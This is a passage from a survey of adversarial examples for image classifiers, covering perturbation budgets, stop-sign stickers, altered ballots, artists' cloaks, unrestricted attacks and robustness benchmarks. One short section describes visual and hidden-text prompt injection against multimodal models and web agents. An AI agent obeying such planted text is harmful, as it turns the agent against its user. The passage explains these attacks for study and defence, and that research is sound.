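For example, suppose the original image has two pixels with values (0, 0), and one image from another class has values (0.8, 0). The direction u is (1, 0), and half the distance between the images is 0.4. Increasing the first pixel by 0.2 gives a threat of 0.5, and increasing it by 0.4 gives a threat of 1. Increasing only the second pixel by 0.9 gives a threat of zero, although this is the largest of the three changes in every norm except L0, where they are equal.

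Muthukumar and colleagues also define an ideal version that uses the true boundaries between classes. They prove that, in this version, any change to a picture that alters its correct label has a threat greater than 1, so a perfect classifier would have a robust accuracy of 100% at a limit of 1. But calculating it requires knowing the correct label of every possible picture, which is the same obstacle that Tramèr and colleagues identified. The practical version only estimates the boundaries from training pictures.

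Muthukumar and colleagues tested the practical version on ImageNet with 30 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They compared these with replacing the photograph with one from a different class. An L-infinity limit strict enough to exclude the replacements also excluded many of the corruptions. Projected displacement excluded the replacements but allowed most of the corruptions. DreamSim, a neural perceptual distance tuned on human judgements of similarity, did the same, but projected displacement needs neither a pretrained network nor such judgements.

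Replacing the whole photograph is an easy case for the measure, however. Tramèr and colleagues' change from a goldfinch to a pineapple had an L2 norm of only 19. The threat can't exceed the norm of the change divided by half the distance to the nearest representative picture from another class. If that distance is 130, which was typical between ImageNet photographs in Gaziv and colleagues' study, the pineapple's threat is at most 19/65, or about 0.29. The threat could exceed 1 only if that picture were less than 38 away. The measure may therefore rate the replacement of a small object as safe.

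One variant addresses part of this problem by counting only changes to the main object, which a separate program outlines. In one example, the threat of a change to the background fell from 1.4 under the basic measure to zero under the variant, while the threat of a change to the object rose from 0.68 to 1.78. Another variant accounts for how similar the classes are, so confusing two breeds of hound counts less against a model than confusing a hound with a fire engine.

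Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. They first limited the L-infinity norm of perturbations to 16/255, then also limited projected displacement to the same value. The second limit raised the best model's accuracy from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12's accuracy rose from 4% to 17% and ViT-S-ConvStem's from 5% to 13%, which moved XCiT-L12 from last place to fifth. Both variants gave similar results.

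Higher scores are expected here because the second limit only takes options away from the attacker. This limit was also much stricter than the limit of 1 in the theorem. The attack may also have been too weak, since Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit and then moved its results inside the second limit. They acknowledge that an attack designed for projected displacement would often give lower, more accurate scores.

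## Stop signs, ballots and whether an attacker has to hide

Pixel norms and perceptual distances both limit how far an attacker may change a picture. A real attacker has reason to stay within such a limit only if a larger change would make the attack fail, for instance because someone would notice it and step in. The most common example in this debate is a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads.

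### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered stop signs so that a classifier would label them as speed limit signs. In one version, they covered the sign with a printed poster that looked like a faded stop sign. In others, they arranged black and white stickers on a real sign to resemble graffiti or abstract art.

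Eykholt and colleagues could not make the change invisible, because a camera has to pick up the perturbation from different distances and angles, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. They therefore aimed for changes that people would see and ignore. Graffiti on road signs is common, so they expected changes that looked like graffiti not to arouse suspicion, but they report no test of how drivers reacted.

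They trained one classifier on US signs and another on German signs plus US stop signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and filmed some of them from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifier labelled as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Photographs | Video from the car |
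|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The tests were easier for the attacker than real traffic would be, because the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the abstract-art pictures less precisely, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label 70% and 60% of the time on average, but still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time.

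A car has to find a sign before it can read it, so it needs a detector, which searches a whole scene for objects, draws a box around each and labels it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suggested this was because a detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern keeps appearing in a slightly different place. They did not claim that detectors were immune, and Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors.

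### Altered signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. The changes were tailored to speed limit signs so that people would be less likely to notice the changes.

Attacks were much less successful in a broader test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks were meant to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The researchers had no access to the internals of the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would carry over to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, three times each.

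The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign function, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to other models. Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 miles per hour, in sunshine on the roof of a car park, so the rates could differ on a road.

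They think one reason for the failures is that many cars keep signs in memory. Three of the four models still had a sign in memory after the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To make such a car miss a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments works at all ten only 35% of the time.

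However, memory can't explain the differences between the cars. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the only car that was fooled had it.

### Covering the sign or knocking it over

Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign has easier methods, such as putting a bag over it, covering it with a picture of another sign, or knocking it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle. A car's memory does not help either, because the car never sees the sign.

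Unlike a bag, stickers leave the sign readable, so human drivers keep stopping and have little reason to report it. An attacker who wants only automated cars to fail, and to keep failing for weeks, would therefore prefer stickers. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen an attack, but this attacker only needs the sign to look like ordinary vandalism and would gain little from making the stickers invisible.

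The objection also affects what a car's designers should do. A self-driving car has to be safe when a storm blows a sign over, when a junction lacks a sign it should have, and when someone wears a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it, whether or not anyone is attacking the car. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a designer should accept more mistakes on ordinary stop signs in exchange for resistance to tiny changes. Carlini and colleagues add that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

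### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit to the model:

| Kind of attack | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that people cannot detect it | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
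| Non-suspicious input | Anything that people would take for a real input | A television advertisement that makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam or malicious software |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Content-preserving and content-constrained attacks differ in where the attacker starts. The illegal streamer has to show tonight's match, while a spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch. The spammer has no original message, so there is no distance from an original to measure.

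Whether an attacker has to hide also depends on who sees or hears the input. Viewers of the stream are on the attacker's side. Someone who posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it needs other people to recognise the victim, but these viewers neither help nor oppose the attack. Guards looking for disguised faces are opponents. A change of audience can move the same attack to another row of the table. For example, an attacker can play a voice assistant any sound that works if nobody is home to hear it.

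Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example. They considered a driver who alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver might want the plate to look normal to the police, but people can review the camera's pictures, so a method that also fools human readers would work better. They also considered a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. The bank can reverse the payment once a clerk compares the cheque with the transaction, so a traditional forgery would be more attractive.

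They accept that an attacker often benefits from a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone discovers it. But if an indistinguishable change fails, the attacker can try a larger one or start from a different picture. A counterexample to their claim would be an attack that fails whenever a careful person could tell the altered version from the original. Two later uses of adversarial perturbations, on printed ballots and on artists' pictures, are closer to such a counterexample than the stop sign is.

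### Printed ballots

Most US voters mark a paper ballot by filling in a small oval bubble next to a candidate's name. A scanner classifies each bubble as filled or empty. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) study what could happen if scanners used neural networks for this. Their attacker has compromised a ballot printing company and adds faint noise to one candidate's empty bubble so that the scanner reads it as filled. If the voter makes no choice in that race, the candidate gains a vote. Even a 10% success rate could reverse a close race that many voters leave blank.

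Mahmood and colleagues write that the altered ballots must be indistinguishable from empty ones, because voters look at them while filling them in. They judged changes below 8/255 unnoticeable on a screen and changes of 16/255 unnoticeable in print.

In a follow-up study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 attacked bubbles, using six kinds of attack on four classifiers. To set the noise limit, six election security experts looked at printed examples and chose the largest level they considered imperceptible. For L-infinity attacks, the most common choice was again 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10 photographs.

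The experts disagreed a lot, which that single number doesn't show. The table gives their choices for each classifier, in pixel steps, and the percentage of printed bubbles that the classifier then misread. Half of the bubbles were empty and half were filled. Attacks usually succeed on all the empty ones first, so an error rate near 50% probably means that the classifier read almost every empty bubble as a vote.

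| Classifier | Limits chosen by the six experts | Misread at 8 steps | Misread at 16 steps | Misread at 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8 | 3.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| Linear classifier | 8, 8, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20 | 16, 16, 16, 16, 32, 32 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 8, 16, 16, 32, 32, 32 | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |

None of the experts accepted 16 steps for CaiT, a transformer. At the levels they did accept, the printed attack rarely worked on CaiT, and the noise was also nearly harmless to ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The linear classifier was the only model on which the L-infinity attack worked well at a level that most of the experts considered imperceptible.

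Other kinds of noise were more effective in print. CaiT misread 49.7% of the bubbles when the noise had an L2 norm of 2, a level that four of the six experts accepted for that network. So an attack can succeed on paper and still go unnoticed by most experts, but this depends on the classifier and the type of noise. Ordinary voters would probably miss more than the experts did, since nobody has told them what to look for, and earlier research found that some voters don't check their printed ballots.

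Voters, however, have no unaltered ballot to compare with the altered one, so the change doesn't have to be imperceptible. They only need to believe that the bubble is empty and that nothing is wrong with the paper. A visible flaw that looked like ordinary poor printing could go unquestioned, much as graffiti on a stop sign does. Gilmer and colleagues call this a non-suspicious input.

Bubbles on a ballot are supposed to be identical, so the neighbouring bubbles show the voter roughly what an unaltered one looks like. White paper also does little to disguise a mark. In practice, the attacker has to stay close to the limit of what people can see, which makes the ballot attack the best candidate for a counterexample. It is still hypothetical, because Mahmood and colleagues used common research models, not the software of any actual voting machine.

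Invisible noise would not keep the attack secret either. If a voter chooses a different candidate, the scanner finds two votes in one race and should return the ballot. Mahmood and colleagues expect that many voters repeatedly asking for new ballots would raise suspicion. Officials can also check the result with a hand count of the paper ballots. The less visible the noise is, the more reliably the people counting will read the bubble as empty, and the more clearly their count will differ from the machine's.

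### Artists who cloak their pictures

Artists use perturbations to protect themselves from image generators. *Glaze* (2023) presents a tool that slightly changes an artist's pictures before they go online. The changes, called cloaks, are meant to stop a generator trained on the pictures from learning to imitate the artist's style. Here the artist is trying to make the model fail, and the altered pictures affect it during training rather than afterwards.

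Artists have a strong reason to keep the changes small, because the picture is their product. Of 1,156 artists surveyed, more than 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art, and more than 88% wanted to use the tool.

The survey result concerns the value of the art rather than whether the change is invisible. An artist may see a faint texture when comparing the two versions and still be happy to publish the cloaked one. Many artists already put visible watermarks on pictures they post. Cloaking is therefore a content-preserving change with a high standard of quality, and the acceptable amount depends on the artist and the picture. Artists would probably accept less change to a flat, pale illustration than to a painting with rough brushwork.

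The cloak doesn't have to go unnoticed by the person copying the style, either. If that person recognises a cloaked picture and leaves it out of the training data, the artist still succeeds. An invisible cloak might delay attempts to remove it, but someone who knows cloaking tools exist can try to remove cloaks from every picture without looking for them.

### What small budgets are good for

If few attackers need to hide, security alone is a weak reason to study only tiny changes. But Gilmer et al. and Carlini et al. give several reasons to keep testing models against them.

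A numerical limit makes a claim precise enough to check. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a good example, a claim of 90% accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access to the model. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack counts as breaking a defence only if it stays within the limits stated for that defence. A claim that a model resists "non-suspicious" changes would be much harder to refute, because people would first have to agree on which pictures look suspicious.

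Small perturbation budgets also let researchers reuse the original picture's label instead of labelling each altered picture. Gilmer and colleagues note that this covers only a tiny part of all possible inputs, and the reused label is sometimes wrong even for those inputs, as with the handwritten digits.

Another reason is that an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. If S is the set of small changes and T is a larger set that contains it, the worst change in T does at least as much damage as the worst one in S, so

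robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S

A model that fails the small test therefore also fails the large one. Carlini and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a model that fails within norm limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

The argument holds for attackers who can upload a file of their choice. It is weaker for physical attacks, because stickers and printers can't reproduce most tiny pixel changes. When Kamal and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 at 16 steps, it misread every bubble in the digital images but none after the images were printed and scanned.

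Resistance to small changes is weak evidence of resistance to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues took Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and altered only the background, leaving the digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. The classifier got every digit wrong. Drawing a single random line across the picture also fooled it, typically within about six attempts. The classifier's defense did not extend to these harder problems, although Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that solutions to the small-change problem would.

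Carlini and colleagues also give two reasons to study adversarial robustness that don't depend on an attacker. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a search for the worst case may find it quickly. The other is to compare models with people. On some tasks, models are about as accurate as people on ordinary pictures, but small changes can push their accuracy below that of random guessing. This result is informative because people hardly respond to the same changes, which suggests that the model relies on something people don't use.

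Gilmer and colleagues don't object to small perturbation budgets in this kind of research, but they would like researchers to present it as work on machine learning instead of security. An error that an attack uncovers is still worth fixing if the fix doesn't have too many drawbacks.

The cost can be calculated. Suppose that a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a points and raises it on attacked inputs by b points. If attacks make up a share p of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors only if

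p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

Gilmer and colleagues cite a defence for which this share was 7.1%, so the gain was about 13 times the loss. The bird classifiers described earlier did much worse. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered photographs by 39.1 points and raised it under a one-step attack by 27.6 points. If all errors are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up 59% of inputs before the training did more good than harm. The trained network also mislabels 65% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker could submit ordinary pictures until one was mislabelled. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it requires no perturbation.

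### Writing that a model can read

Newer models that accept both pictures and text can read writing in a scene, so attackers can fool them simply by adding visible words. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, labelled the apple an iPod. Anyone looking at the picture can see both the note and the apple it is stuck to.

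The risk is greater for agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip online. An agent may treat writing on a web page or in a photograph as an instruction. If the user follows every step, the attacker has to make the writing look like a normal part of the page, but if the agent works alone, the attacker can write whatever is effective. Web pages can also contain text that the agent reads but people don't see. Hiding text this way is easy and doesn't depend on keeping pixel changes small.

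Limits on pixel changes therefore describe this kind of attack poorly. Black letters on a white note change some pixels by almost the full brightness range, and an L-infinity limit large enough to allow that would allow nearly any picture.

Developers can't solve the problem by training models to ignore writing, because models often need it to respond correctly. A robot should act on an "out of order" note on a lift, and a car should follow a temporary road sign but not the same words on a T-shirt. The model therefore has to infer who put the text there and whether it applies to the task.

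## Visible changes that leave the correct answer the same

An attacker who sticks a note on an apple has no reason to keep the pixel changes small. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that put no limit on the change. Attackers could submit any picture, whether altered, photographed or generated, as long as people agreed on what it showed.

### Bird or bicycle

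Brown and colleagues chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can do it reliably for any picture and ordinary classifiers already get every normal test picture right.

Under the proposed rules, a defender submits a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers receive its code and parameters. To break it, an attacker needs one picture that every human judge labels a bird and the model labels a bicycle, or the reverse. The first model to remain unbroken for 90 days wins half the prize money, and the rest goes to attackers.

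At least three people judge each picture. They must be certain that it contains one of the two objects and no trace of the other, not even a toy or a drawing. The object must fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. One doubtful judge is enough to reject the picture.

The contest needs these strict rules because an attacker's picture may not be based on an original, in which case the organisers have no existing label to copy. The judges have to supply the label, and if they disagree, there is no correct answer to compare the model's answer with. Excluding ambiguous pictures also leaves a gap between the classes where the model can change its answer. The precision argument about pandas and gibbons relied on the same kind of gap. But the rules also exclude some pictures that matter in practice, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van.

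A model can abstain on every attacked picture without penalty, so it doesn't have to recognise every strange bird, as long as it never confidently calls one a bicycle. To rule out models that always abstain, the organisers require each model to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Allowing abstention suits a system that can ask a person for help, but an attacker could still disrupt a system by making it abstain all the time.

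Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries for a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two change pixel values, and the third shifts and rotates the picture. Each model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. An ordinary ResNet classified 92.2% of the shifted and rotated pictures correctly, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of the pictures from the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three attacks.

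The full contest does not seem to have followed. The organisers still write on its GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, that they are checking Qin and Uesato's entry and "preparing to launch" the second phase. A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks, because Brown and colleagues had stopped both pixel attacks with a trivial defence that added random noise to the input and rounded the model's output probabilities to 0 or 1. It is still unknown whether any model could withstand 90 days of attacks of any kind.

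### Warping

Researchers have developed several kinds of large change meant to preserve what a picture shows. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents stAdv, an attack that moves parts of the picture slightly instead of adjusting its brightness. For each pixel of the new picture, stAdv picks a nearby point in the original and copies the value there. If the point lies between pixels, the attack uses a weighted average of the four nearest.

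The attack searches for the displacements that minimise

L_adv + τ L_flow

The first term falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting the label the attacker wants. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring displacements, so it is small for a smooth bend and large for a ripple. The constant τ sets the balance between the two terms.

A warp, like the line shifted by one pixel, can be large in a pixel norm and still hard to see. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by a quarter of a pixel can change a pixel's value by about 64 steps.

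The attack produced the chosen label for more than 99.9% of handwritten digits and about 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs. It succeeded 30% to 49% of the time against CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained on pixel changes, compared with 5% to 23% for two standard pixel attacks.

Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original picture beside its warped version for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. People chose the warped version in 47.01% of 2,740 trials, with a margin of 1.96 points. That range excludes 50%, so they could tell the difference slightly better than chance. If they spotted the warp on some trials and guessed on the rest, they spotted it about 6% of the time. However, these warps only had to fool an ordinary Inception v3, and a more robust network might have required larger ones.

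### Recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, change all the colours in a picture by a single rule. A pixel attack adds a separate amount to each value, but their attack, ReColorAdv, applies the same function f to every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack changes an image's colours by a single rule, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, which preserves outlines and shading. The attack limits how far any colour can move and penalises rules that move similar colours in different directions. With colours described by red, green and blue values, the limit was about 25 pixel steps, and the attack cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%. Accuracy fell to 3.0% when they used a colour scale that better matches the differences people see.

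They also combined recolouring with warping and with ordinary pixel changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage of pictures that differently trained networks classified correctly. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel changes | Recolouring | Warping | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Against recolouring | 88.7 | 5.7 | 45.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
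| Against pixel changes | 84.8 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| TRADES, against pixel changes | 84.4 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

Training against small pixel changes protected networks from recolouring even better than training against recolouring did. This supports the view that training against small changes also helps a model handle larger ones. But it protected networks much less against warping, and hardly at all against the combined attack.

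Laidlaw and Feizi measured visibility with LPIPS, the learned distance, and reported no human ratings. Other recolouring attacks try to choose believable colours. *ColorFool* (2019) preserves shapes and chooses which areas to recolour based on what they show. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) takes its colours from a library of realistic colour distributions. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced a colour attack and a texture attack, and concluded from a user study that they "consistently fool human subjects".

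### Images from generative models

An attacker can also create an adversarial picture without starting from an existing one. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, do this with a conditional generative model, which produces pictures of a requested class. The requested class serves as a provisional label, but people still have to check it, because the model may produce something unrecognisable or an object of another class.

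Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers these steps towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and describes the results as an unlimited supply of natural adversarial examples. Other diffusion attacks start from a photograph and alter the model's compressed description of it. A small change to this description can affect textures, edges or the whole background.

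### How many attacks pass as unaltered pictures

Researchers often called such pictures natural or imperceptible without good evidence. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on unrestricted attacks had tested their pictures on people, and that none of those tests gave statistically significant results.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that used human judgement to decide the winner. About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions. In the final round, five people compared each successful picture with its original. A picture scored nothing if most of them thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise, its score depended on its visual quality.

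Although the contest allowed any change, the winning team used a standard L-infinity attack. The team tried seven limits on how much any pixel could change, from 4 to 64 steps, and picked the smallest that seemed likely to work on each picture. Small changes can help an attacker even when the rules don't require them, because they are a simple way to keep the picture's meaning and quality. Still, the team's successful pictures averaged only 2.85 out of 5 on the combined score for meaning and quality.

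*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more rigorous test and applied it to six attacks. Each of 346 people rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, mixed together, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw one picture at a time and did not necessarily see its original, so the study measured whether pictures looked suspicious. It excluded participants who failed tests of colour vision, comprehension or attention.

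They also counted an attack as passing only if there was positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by less than 0.2 points. This corrected the common mistake of treating a statistically insignificant difference as no difference, when the study may simply have had too few participants.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Average rating of altered pictures | Average rating of real pictures |
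|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the six attacks passed. The best, AdvPP, left a gap of 1.1 points and rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often but was the easiest for people to spot. The cAdv attack is the recolouring method from the 2019 paper that had reported fooling people. Fazlija and colleagues then tested a seventh attack, an unrestricted variant of the method that won the 2021 contest. Its gap was 1.0 points, five times the tolerance, and it fooled the classifier with only 108 of 2,966 pictures.

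Several features of the study made it hard for attacks to pass. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of 4/255, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes than they would have needed against an ordinary network. Participants knew they were looking for modifications, and the comprehension test removed 117 people who could not reliably identify obviously altered pictures. That filter probably had little effect, though, since adding back seven people who narrowly failed it raised cAdv's rating only from −1.67 to −1.65.

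The results are also averages, and some of DiffAttack's pictures did fool people. An attacker who needs only one convincing picture can generate many and pick the best. The study included no attack that works purely by warping, so it does not contradict Xiao and colleagues' result.

Automated ratings were a poor substitute for the participants' judgments. A combination of eight automatic measures of image quality ranked Natural Color Fool first. GPT-4o rated about nine in ten pictures from four of the attacks as modified, but only 29% of AdvPP's. It could still serve as a first screen, because rating a full set of 2,966 pictures costs about $5, compared with roughly £215 for a study with people.

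### A definition without a budget

The SCOOTER participants could usually see that a picture had been altered, but nobody asked them what it showed. A bird with purple wings looks edited, but the correct label is still "bird". Whether such a picture counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires people to give altered pictures their original labels and to rate them about as real as the originals.

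Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, drops the second requirement. Many systems process millions of pictures with nobody watching, he argues, so an attacker has no need to hide. If f gives the model's answer and g gives the oracle label, and the model classifies the original x correctly, then x′ is an adversarial example when

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

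The correct label is unchanged, but the model's answer is wrong. The small-budget definition instead limits the distance between x and x′ and keeps the original label.

Suppose x is a handwritten 3 in white ink on black paper, stored in colour, and the L-infinity budget is 0.4. The table shows which answers each definition counts as errors after each of three changes.

| Change to the 3 | Largest change to any value | Correct label | Errors with a budget of 0.4 | Errors under Borji's definition |
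|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp: bend the strokes sideways by one pixel | 1 | 3 | None, because the change is over budget | Any answer except 3 |
| Recolour: turn the white ink pale yellow | 0.5 | 3 | None, because the change is over budget | Any answer except 3 |
| Relabel: add faint strokes and fade old ones until people read an 8 | 0.4 | 8 | Any answer except 3, including 8 | None, because the label changed |

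The small-budget test leaves out the two changes that would not mislead any reader, and it counts a correct reading of the 8 as an error. The last row is an exception to Borji's claim that his formula includes the older one as a special case. His definition also doesn't cover a model that keeps answering "3" after the digit has become an 8. Counting that as an error requires the simpler condition f(x′) ≠ g(x′), which Borji gives separately for inputs that merely cause a model to fail. The bird-or-bicycle contest uses this condition, limited to pictures on which all the judges agree.

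### What the wider definition costs

Without a perturbation budget, researchers can't assume the original label still applies, so people have to check the pictures. For this reason, Brown and colleagues planned to accept only ten attacks a day from each team. As with the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, each new model would need a new round of labelling.

Proofs also become much harder, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures that people would call a bird. The certified digit classifier's guarantee covered every picture within 0.4 of a given digit, a set that one line of mathematics describes. A developer could try to certify a simpler family, such as all changes of up to 10% in overall brightness, but the guarantee would cover only that family. The bird-or-bicycle contest accepted 90 days without a successful attack in place of a proof, though such a record would show only that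 nobody had found a mistake yet.

The most serious difficulty with Borji's formula is that it makes adversarial error hard to separate from ordinary error. The only relation it requires between x′ and x is that they have the same label. If x is a photograph of a sparrow labelled "bird", then x′ could be an unaltered photograph of an ostrich. Taken literally, the formula makes any misclassified bird an adversarial example for every bird that the model classifies correctly.

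By that standard, the test set attack, which only tries ordinary pictures, defeats even a very accurate model. If a model mislabels 1% of bird photographs, the chance that it labels all 100 photographs in a random sample correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 photographs, the chance is about 0.004%. A score based on the worst case would be zero for nearly every model, so it would not help a developer choose between them.

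### Curves and unforeseen attacks

Borji accepts the overlap, calling robustness and generalisation "two sides of the same coin". He wants researchers to study them together, since human vision shows that a system can be good at both. He widened the definition to make the problem harder, hoping to push researchers towards new kinds of models that rely more on shape and less on texture.

Instead of a single score, he proposes a curve that shows a model's accuracy as one kind of change, such as rotation or blur, gradually increases. Psychologists draw similar curves for people, so one graph can show where the model starts to fail and people do not. The usual benchmark measures accuracy at only one small size of change, and two models that tie there could differ greatly at larger sizes.

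Borji's curves are hypothetical, and he describes a fully robust model as one whose accuracy stays perfect however large the change is. That is too strong, because enough blur leaves nothing to recognise. The curve is meaningful only up to the point where careful viewers stop giving the original label, so people still have to find that point. But they can do this once for each kind of change and set of pictures, which takes much less work than judging every attack on every model.

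In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test called ImageNet-UA on a similar idea. It contains six attacks that developers are asked not to use in training. One is a version of warping, and others add fog, snow or a striped texture, or alter the picture in its compressed JPEG form. Each attack optimises its own settings. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow chosen this way causes more errors than heavy random snow.

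Every attack runs at six sizes. The score compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack achieves:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies)

With only two sizes, a model that scores 60% and 20% where the best results are 80% and 40% would get 100 × (60 + 20)/(80 + 40), or about 67. Dividing by the best results prevents one very strong attack from dominating the average.

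Kang and colleagues used the suite to test networks trained against L-infinity changes of different sizes. The table shows each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, its score against L-infinity attacks and its average score on the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training budget, in pixel steps | Unaltered accuracy | L-infinity score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
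| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a budget of four steps tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so training on small changes helps with some larger ones. Beyond eight steps, the two scores diverged. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 added 17 points against L-infinity attacks but lost almost five against unforeseen ones. A developer who looked only at the L-infinity score would have chosen the wrong network for defending against fog or snow attacks. Training against L2 changes gave the best score on unforeseen attacks, 50.7.

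A fixed suite avoids most of the problems of the wider definition. It doesn't need judges for each new model, and it doesn't count every ordinary mistake as an attack. But it covers only the changes its designers thought of, and Kang and colleagues state that it offers no guarantee against others. It also stops being a test of unforeseen attacks once developers train on its attacks. A later version of the paper introduces eighteen new attacks, which makes the suite harder to prepare for, but attackers can still invent others.
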